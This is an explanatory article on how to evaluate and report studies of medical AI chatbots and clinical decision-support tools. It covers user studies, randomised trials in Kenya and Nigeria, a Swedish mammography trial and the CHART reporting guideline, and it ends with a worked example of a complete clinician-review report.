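The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disputed the label for the asthma case, which accounts for 28 of the 33 failures in the original study. The original three physicians could have shared a mistake despite their high agreement (kappa). But the auditor was only one doctor, and the argument for sending the patient to the emergency department is strong in the version with test results, which showed raised blood carbon dioxide and lung function well below the patient's best. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of the 16 responses to that version.

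The objection is a good reason not to treat 52% as the failure rate in everyday use, but it doesn't explain the asthma result. It also depends on the assumption that a real conversation would lead to better advice, and when researchers in Oxford had people use earlier models, conversation made the results worse.

### What people did with the answers

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024. Three doctors revised ten everyday scenarios until they agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions behind their choice. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly search engines and trusted health sites.

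| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a chatbot, and chose the right action about as often. On their own, the models were excellent at naming conditions but chose the wrong action in more than 40% of cases.

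The researchers found that correct diagnoses were lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with users, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Second, users had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then wrote down, 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had chosen at random.

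A panel that read these transcripts for correctness would miss most of these failures. If someone with a sudden, terrible headache asked only whether stress can cause headaches, an accurate answer to that question would pass. Reviewers who had the full scenario could notice that the user left out how sudden and severe the headache was, but they still couldn't see which condition the user chose, because participants chose after the conversation ended. A transcript in which the model names the right condition along with a wrong one looks like a success even if the user then picks the wrong one.

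The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human participants also failed to predict how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

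The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully, or panic. The models are also old. The newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested in 2026 asked at least one direct question in 37% of their free-text answers. Such questions could reduce the first loss but would do less for the second, since people would still have to recognise the right suggestion. Only another study with real users can show how much newer models have narrowed the gap.

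### Three tests of one tool in Kenya

Clinicians should be better than the public at using an AI system's advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to open a red one before continuing.

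Penda began with a clinician review. Its own quality team scored 100 randomly chosen outputs from an early version of the tool in 2024 and found none unsafe, although one case had too little documentation to judge. Even with no unsafe outputs among the other 99, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. The audit also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether officers with the tool made fewer mistakes than officers without it.

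A much larger study in 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues), added that comparison. Penda gave a new version of the tool, based on GPT-4o, to half of its clinicians, and independent physicians rated notes from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half.

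Comparing two groups makes the same kind of review much more informative, because an unusually strict physician marks down both groups and the difference between them changes much less. Any remaining bias comes from differences between the groups, which random assignment evens out on average, or from reviewers who know which notes had AI help, a problem that blinding addresses. The study covered 39,849 visits but only 106 clinicians, so a few exceptionally careful ones in one group could noticeably affect the result.

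Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which made the underlying model, but the study still included patients' own accounts, which were less impressive than the error ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial, run between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts rated 2,000 of the notes, and epocrates reports that the raters were blinded. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

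| Study | What reviewers found in the notes | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Not feeling better: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without |
| Agweyu and colleagues, 2026 | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times | Treatment failed: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

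The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, in favour of AI. Adjusting for clinic and clinician was important because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which the researchers convert to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be large, though a small one remains quite possible.

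The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, announced that the tool had "improved clinician decisions". The evidence is the experts' opinion of the notes. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, they found no significant improvement.

Better notes might not lead to measurably better health, partly because treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without AI, leaving little room for improvement. Officers also often disregarded the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts.

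The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. For example, it shows a red signal when vital signs are missing, so a clinician who uses it will tend to write fuller notes. A blinded reviewer can't tell whether the clinician examined the patient more thoroughly or only wrote more down.

The tool may still help some patients. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician who says the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial had too few patients to detect rare cases like this one.

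### Reviewers who had examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, community health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined each patient separately, which made it possible to check what the health worker's note left out. The physician also provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

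The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the tool's feedback, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that figure by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

Senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital then reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients. Like most people who review AI answers, they had not met the patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 47% of the revised ones. They judged the revised plan less harmful for 38% of patients and the original less harmful for 13%. The physicians who had examined these 59 patients slightly preferred the original plans, by about 41% to 34%.

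This is the most direct evidence so far that reading notes can make an AI tool look better than it is. But the study included only 59 patients, chosen because the physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed a lot, so the size of the disagreement is very uncertain. The senior doctors may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the doctors with more training may have better understood the long-term risk.

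Laboratory tests supported the physicians who had seen the patients, at least for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They were no better at testing the patients who turned out to be ill.

The study also shows how a small slip in blinding can create an apparent benefit. For the first few weeks, a software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan before the revised one. After fixing the error, the researchers found that physicians judged whichever plan came first more harshly. When physicians rated which plan was less harmful, the AI's advantage was about three percentage points in random order, but would have appeared to be about ten if the original had always come first. The researchers dropped the early ratings. They also asked physicians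 to guess which plan had AI help. The physicians guessed somewhat better than chance and rated a plan more favourably if they thought it had AI help, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the result.

### Counting cancers instead of opinions

In breast screening, researchers can compare AI with ordinary practice on interval cancers, an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI's work. Gommers and colleagues use this term for breast cancers diagnosed after a mammogram that seemed clear, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are tumours that the mammogram's readers overlooked, and others are new and fast-growing.

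The Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every image. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

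The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). Radiologists using AI found a significantly larger share of the cancers than the 73.8% found by standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The AI group required 44% less reading work, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

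Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test because they have usually caused symptoms. Radiologists rereading the images could not have counted them because nobody yet knew which women would be diagnosed later.

Several news reports claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer wrote that AI reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also described a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than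 standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did, which is valuable for a country short of radiologists. This result applies to radiologists working with AI, not to AI reading mammograms alone.

### What controlled studies cost

The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare fewer than 200 interval cancers. Trials of language models in primary care may need to be just as large. Simulations after the Penda trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take over 100,000 patients. The model cost four US cents per patient, but the researchers also had to screen 17,626 people, obtain consent and contact patients afterwards. They decided not to extend the trial.

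Publication is slow too. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The last patients joined the Penda trial in July 2025, and its results for GPT-4o came out about a year later, when other researchers were testing GPT-5.4. The main ChatGPT Health test took three days, but by the time OpenAI responded to the results, it was already working on changes to the product.

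Controlled studies often take place in narrow settings. Penda is a single private network in a city, and its regular audits probably leave less for an AI tool to improve. A rural public clinic might benefit more, or it might lack the staff and equipment to act on the tool's advice. A study can also miss a benefit if officers who have the tool pass on what they learn to colleagues in the same clinic who don't have it.

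Old trials remain useful after newer models replace the ones they tested. The odds ratio of 0.77 applies only to GPT-4o at Penda, and nobody should quote it for a newer model. But the finding that experts can rate notes as clearly better while patients recover at about the same rate remains relevant, because it concerns the method of review. Investigators can also save time by rerunning the same vignettes on each new version and reserving trials for the claims that need them. Such trials are becoming more common. Agweyu and colleagues cite two others from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary-care chatbot designed with local communities.

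A developer doesn't need a trial for every claim. The table gives the weakest design that can support each one.

| Claim | Weakest design that can support it | What the study must include |
|---|---|---|
| The system can give a dangerous answer | Informal check | One answer that good sources show to be dangerous |
| Doctors accept 95% of its answers to these questions | Structured clinician review | A random sample of the questions and more than one reviewer |
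| It judges the urgency of written cases correctly | Structured vignette test | Many different conditions, and an answer key set without sight of the outputs |
| A certain remark changes its advice | Structured vignette test | Prompts that differ only in that remark |
| Its diagnoses are correct | Diagnostic accuracy study | A reference standard independent of the system, such as a biopsy or follow-up |
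| People make better decisions with it | Randomised user study | Real users, and a control group with their usual sources |
| Clinicians write better notes with it | Randomised trial in care | Blinded review of notes from both groups |
| Clinicians choose better treatment with it | Randomised trial in care | Laboratory tests, or judgements by someone who examined the patients |
| Patients do better, or no worse, with it | Randomised trial in care | Outcomes counted in enough patients, with any margin for "no worse" set in advance |
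| Serious events are rare among patients who use it | Prospective observational study | Follow-up of a very large number of patients |

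## Reporting a clinician review

Readers can tell whether a study's design supports its claims only if the investigators report how they ran it. "Our answers were reviewed by doctors" could describe one doctor reading ten answers or seven specialists spending a month on 2,000. Reports of clinical trials have long had the same problem, and many medical journals now ask authors to follow a reporting guideline.

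### What a reporting guideline is for

A reporting guideline is a checklist, diagram or text that sets out what authors should include when they write up a particular type of study. The first one for clinical trials, CONSORT, appeared in 1996. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) describes such a list as the minimum readers need to understand what the researchers did and found.

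They object to the common misuse of grading papers by the share of checklist items included. One team may call a paper well reported if it covers 70% of the items, while another requires 80%. Two papers with the same score may also lack very different things. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, concedes that her own team had used such a total score, which gives every item equal weight. On a 39-point checklist, a chatbot study missing only a structured abstract and one missing only a reference standard would both score 38.

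A weak study can still get a perfect score for reporting. If a paper states that one unblinded doctor read 12 answers she had picked herself, it describes the review honestly, but the review still can't support an error rate. Reporting guidelines may improve research indirectly, because a team that knows it will have to describe its blinding may decide to blind its reviewers. But in 2010, *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* cited only anecdotal support for the belief that guidelines lead to better-run studies, though it cited growing evidence that they are associated with better reports.

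### How researchers developed CHART

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is the guideline that best fits a clinician review of a chatbot. Huo, Collins and colleagues set out the checklist in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) and explained each entry in a companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025).

The group began with 137 studies of chatbots' health advice, all published within a year of ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% gave basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. The group drew up 120 candidate items and invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors and patients, to vote on them in a Delphi survey. Participants voted, saw the results and comments, and voted again, with 531 people completing both rounds. A panel of 48 then settled the list in three four-hour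 video meetings in 2024. Finally, researchers who had published earlier chatbot studies tested the draft on published papers.

This process shows that many experts consider the items important, but not that studies reporting them are more trustworthy. The group also admits that it did not record each voter's professional background, though CHART requires this kind of detail about evaluators.

| CHART item | What authors have to report |
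|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | That the study tests a chatbot on health evidence or advice |
| 2. Background | Why they did the study, who would use the chatbot, and what they compared it with |
| 3. Model identifiers | Name, version and date of the model and the chatbot, and whether they are open or proprietary |
| 4. Model details | Whether they used an existing model as it was, altered it or built a new one |
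| 5. Prompt engineering | The prompts, where they came from, who wrote them and how they changed |
| 6. Query strategy | How, when and where they put the prompts to the chatbot, and all its answers |
| 7. Performance evaluation | The reference standard, the rating process, and who the evaluators were |
| 8. Sample size | How they decided on it |
| 9. Data analysis | Statistical methods, and any test of whether the chatbot repeats its answers |
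| 10. Results | How often answers met the reference standard, what was wrong with the others, and any harmful, biased or misleading answers |
| 11. Discussion | How the results fit other evidence, with strengths, limitations and implications |
| 12. Open science | Conflicts of interest, funding, ethical approval, protocol and access to data |

Authors have to identify the exact version of the model, and the companion paper gives "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as an example. "ChatGPT" is not enough, because companies can update a model without announcing it. Authors also have to state whether each prompt had its own chat and give the day, month, year, city and country of their queries, since local medical advice and the available models both vary.

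The item on the reference standard is more permissive. The companion paper ranks evidence-based clinical guidelines as the most important source of correct answers, but its list also includes textbooks and the investigators themselves. A study can therefore satisfy CHART even if the same doctors read an answer and decide what the correct one would have been, as long as the paper discloses this. Researchers should also decide in advance how to classify evasive answers, such as one that calls a cancer test "reasonable" without recommending it.

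Authors should explain how they chose their sample size of independent answers, ideally with a calculation made before the study. The companion paper calls for a confidence interval with every main result, which would make it harder to present a dozen good answers as proof of safety.

Authors must also describe how they looked for harmful answers in as much detail as how they judged correctness. The companion paper suggests a graded scale, such as the World Health Organization's, which runs from no harm to death. According to the paper, readers' judgements of harm are subjective, and a randomised trial may be needed to show that a chatbot is a safe alternative to ordinary care.

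### Evaluators, blinding and agreement

In three CHART entries, authors report the number and characteristics of the people who rated the answers, whether patients or other members of the public took part, and whether the raters knew which chatbot they were judging.

It sets no minimum for any of these. Investigators may use a single evaluator if they disclose that there was only one. The companion paper asks for each evaluator's specific clinical expertise because experts may judge an answer by their own practice instead of the stated reference standard, and readers can watch for this only if they know who the experts were. Investigators only have to say whether they used blinding.

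The most serious omission is that none of CHART's 39 entries requires authors to report how often the evaluators disagreed. CHART uses "reproducibility" to mean whether the chatbot gives the same answer again, not whether a doctor gives the same rating. The companion paper mentions kappa as one possible measure of how well a chatbot's answers match the reference standard. Its advice on blinding comes closest to addressing disagreement, suggesting that studies could measure how far evaluators' judgements match, or give evaluators deliberately better and worse answers and see how they rate them. That resembles planting errors and is excellent advice, but authors can ignore it and still complete the checklist.

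This omission matters because physicians can disagree on more than a fifth of judgements even with a written criterion, as the HealthBench data show. A study could follow CHART fully and still leave readers unable to tell whether its 8% error rate would hold with a different panel.

CHART also barely covers automated graders. Its flow diagram has a space for the number of automated evaluators, but no entry specifically requires evidence that they agree with doctors.

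### A complete report of a weak study

The companion paper illustrates a completed checklist with an invented study of ChatGPT's advice on appendicitis. The group states that the study is an example of reporting, not of good methods, so it also illustrates that completing the checklist doesn't establish that a study's methods are good.

In the invented study, a surgical resident took prompts from a surgical society's guideline and, with a patient's help, revised them until ChatGPT's answers improved. The resident and the patient then rated the answers to 60 cases against the same guideline. They knew which chatbot they were rating, and a senior surgeon helped settle their disagreements. ChatGPT gave the right advice in 58 cases. Nobody tested whether it would give the same answers if asked again.

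The report discloses all of this, so a careful reader can see why the 97% is weak evidence of how well the chatbot would answer patients, who don't revise their questions until it does well. The 95% interval for the failure rate is also wide, from about 1% to 11%, and the report omits how often the two raters disagreed.

It also contradicts itself. ChatGPT advised against surgery in both of its wrong answers. The team asked two more surgeons about one of these answers, and they thought the advice could cause considerable harm by delaying an operation. Yet the team wrote in the entry for harmful answers that it had detected none. Both entries are complete, so an editor who checked only that they were filled in would miss the contradiction.

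### Whether studies follow CHART

CHART is already in use, and the best way to use it is to follow it from the start of a study. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a study of answers to Chinese patients with visual field defects, did this and recorded model identifiers, dates and prompts during the work. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* also reports that CHART guided both the design and the write-up, and includes the completed checklist.

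Other teams seem to have turned to CHART late. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a study of 15 queries from July 2026, acknowledges following it only where records permitted. If nobody recorded a model's version on the day, researchers can't recover it later by using a checklist.

Readers often learn little from a completed form alone. In *CHART Checklist*, the form that accompanies one preprint, the entries for the number of evaluators and for blinding give only the page number 8, so readers have to turn to that page and judge what is there. Another form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, has "N/A" for the reference standard because the study did not use one. That can be a good choice for a study of tone or readability, but a study without a reference standard can't report accuracy as a share of correct answers.

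Nobody appears to have published an audit of how closely studies follow CHART. A useful audit would compare recent papers with the 137 early studies to see whether more than 40% now report the date of their queries. The auditors would first have to turn each checklist entry into precise questions with a scoring rule. Logullo and colleagues point out that TRIPOD's developers have done this for their own checklist, which covers prediction models. Until someone does the same for CHART, a study's claim to have followed it is mainly a reason to expect that the details are somewhere in the paper.

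### Guidelines for other types of study

CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. For these, Huo and colleagues recommend using CHART together with a guideline for the study's design. Five other guidelines are relevant to medical AI: GRRAS, STARD-AI, TRIPOD-LLM, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI.

| Guideline | Type of study | What authors report about human judgement |
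|---|---|---|
| GRRAS (2011) | Agreement between raters, or of one rater with herself | How many raters there were, their training, whether they worked independently, and their agreement with its margin of error |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI system | What the reference standard was, and whether the people who applied it could see the AI's result |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of a language model for health care | Assessors' qualifications and instructions, and how far they agreed |
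| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How often clinicians followed the system's advice, and why they departed from it |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial of an AI system | What expertise users needed, how the output entered into their decisions, and what errors the system made |

The trial at Penda's clinics in Kenya falls under CONSORT-AI. DECIDE-AI reasonably fits a pilot like the one in Utah, where the reasons for the doctors' objections are more informative than their overall rate of agreement. For the chest-pain review, the investigators should use CHART and add the details about raters that GRRAS requires, which fill CHART's largest gap. TRIPOD-LLM also covers agreement between assessors, so a team that wants only one checklist and cares most about its panel might prefer it.

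In a 2024 review, Tam and colleagues found that none of the AI guidelines they considered, including STARD-AI and CONSORT-AI, specifically covered how people evaluate language models' answers. CHART and TRIPOD-LLM have since narrowed that gap but not closed it. In July 2026, the MedQADE paper *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* compared automated graders with ten physicians and reported that no established checklist for a particular study design directly applied to its work.

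It is true that nobody has written a guideline for studies that build a test and validate its graders, but GRRAS would have suited the part about agreement between physicians, and TRIPOD-LLM would have suited much of the rest. The team still reported its panel thoroughly, including how it assigned questions to physicians and how it handled their disagreements.

### QUEST's recommendations for the rating itself

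A reporting guideline is most useful once there are results to report. For advice on running the review, investigators can use QUEST, a framework that Tam and colleagues built from their literature review. It has three phases: planning; implementation and adjudication; and scoring and review. The name comes from five principles for judging an answer, which the team divides into 17 dimensions.

| Principle | Dimensions |
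|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding of the question, logical reasoning |
| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, awareness of its own limits, fabrication or plagiarism |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction |

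Tam and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators who resemble the people who will use the system. They also recommend giving every evaluator a written checklist that defines each option on the scale, so that a 4 for accuracy means the same to everyone. They want investigators to blind the evaluators routinely and describe how they did it.

The list of dimensions is a useful reminder of what a form might leave out, but putting all 17 on one form would be a mistake. A doctor who reads a single answer can't rate its consistency, which requires comparing several answers to the same question. She also can't reliably judge from memory whether the answer is current if her own knowledge is out of date. Trust and satisfaction describe the reader's reaction, and a fluent wrong answer may score well on both.

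In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, five experts rated the answers of five models on seven dimensions. The paper gives the experts' specialties and says they each had at least 15 years of experience. To hide each model's identity, the researchers removed its typical opening and closing phrases and its list of references. Removing the references made the models harder to recognise, but also prevented the experts from noticing invented ones. Readers can work this out because the paper describes exactly what the researchers removed.

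### Rewriting "our answers were reviewed by doctors"

The following paragraph shows what a developer would have to write instead of that sentence. The product, people and numbers in it are invented.

> In March 2026 we tested version 2.1 of our assistant on chest-pain questions from adults. We drew 300 questions at random from the 4,100 that patients sent to one clinic in Leeds in 2025, enough to measure a failure rate of around 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Between 2 and 6 March we typed each question into our public website in Leeds, in a new chat. Before seeing any answers, two cardiologists used the national guideline to write down how urgent each case was and what a good answer had to contain. Three other doctors (two family doctors and a cardiologist, with 9 to 22 years in practice) then passed or failed each answer independently. We paid them by the hour, and none had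 worked for us before. We mixed in 60 answers by doctors and hid who had written each one, but the reviewers still guessed the source correctly 68% of the time. We counted an answer as a failure if at least two reviewers failed it, and 24 of the 300 failed (8%, 95% interval 5.4% to 11.6%). The reviewers disagreed on 42 answers, and kappa was 0.48. The two cardiologists checked the 24 failures and confirmed 21 as errors. Five of these told a patient who needed emergency care to wait. We had also planted errors in 40 extra answers, and the reviewers caught 28 of them, so we estimate that about 10% of the assistant's answers contain a real error. When we asked 50 of the questions five times each, the advice on urgency changed for six. We registered our plan in January and have published the questions, answers and ratings. This review does not show what patients do after reading an answer, or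 whether they recover better. We released version 2.2 in May and have not tested it.

A report that followed only CHART could have left out the kappa, the reviewers' guesses and the planted errors. A marketing department would probably most want to cut the planted errors, because they raise the estimated error rate from 7% to 10%.

The rule for counting failures is just as important. Suppose that, of 300 answers, all three reviewers passed 246, exactly one reviewer failed 30, exactly two failed 12 and all three failed 12. The developer could truthfully write that doctors unanimously approved 82% of the answers, that most of the panel approved 92%, or that at least one doctor approved 96%. A reader who sees only the 96% can't work out the other two figures.

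Reports of clinician reviews often omit a sentence on what the review does not show, though it is easy to write. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* is a good model. Its researchers asked five chatbots 61 questions and found unsafe or potentially misleading content in answers from all five. They state that their ratings do not establish a stable ranking of the chatbots or show whether users would understand the answers or how safe the chatbots are in real use.

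A developer with room for only one sentence could write: "In March 2026, a panel of three outside doctors failed 8% of version 2.1's answers to 300 chest-pain questions from one clinic." This sentence leaves out the errors the panel missed, so it should link to the full paragraph.

### Questions to ask about any such claim

- Is the claim about correct answers, better decisions or better health?
- Which version did the doctors review, when, and is it the one people use now?
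- Where did the questions come from, and could anyone have chosen them after seeing the answers?
- Who decided what the right answer was, and had they already read the system's answer?
- Who were the reviewers, who paid them, and did they know whose answers they were reading?
- How many reviewers read each answer, how often did they disagree, and what happened when they did?
- How many answers failed, out of how many, and what could the worst one have done to a patient?
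- Did anyone plant errors to test the reviewers, and how many did they miss?
- Did the developer commit itself in advance to publishing the result, or could it have kept a bad one to itself?
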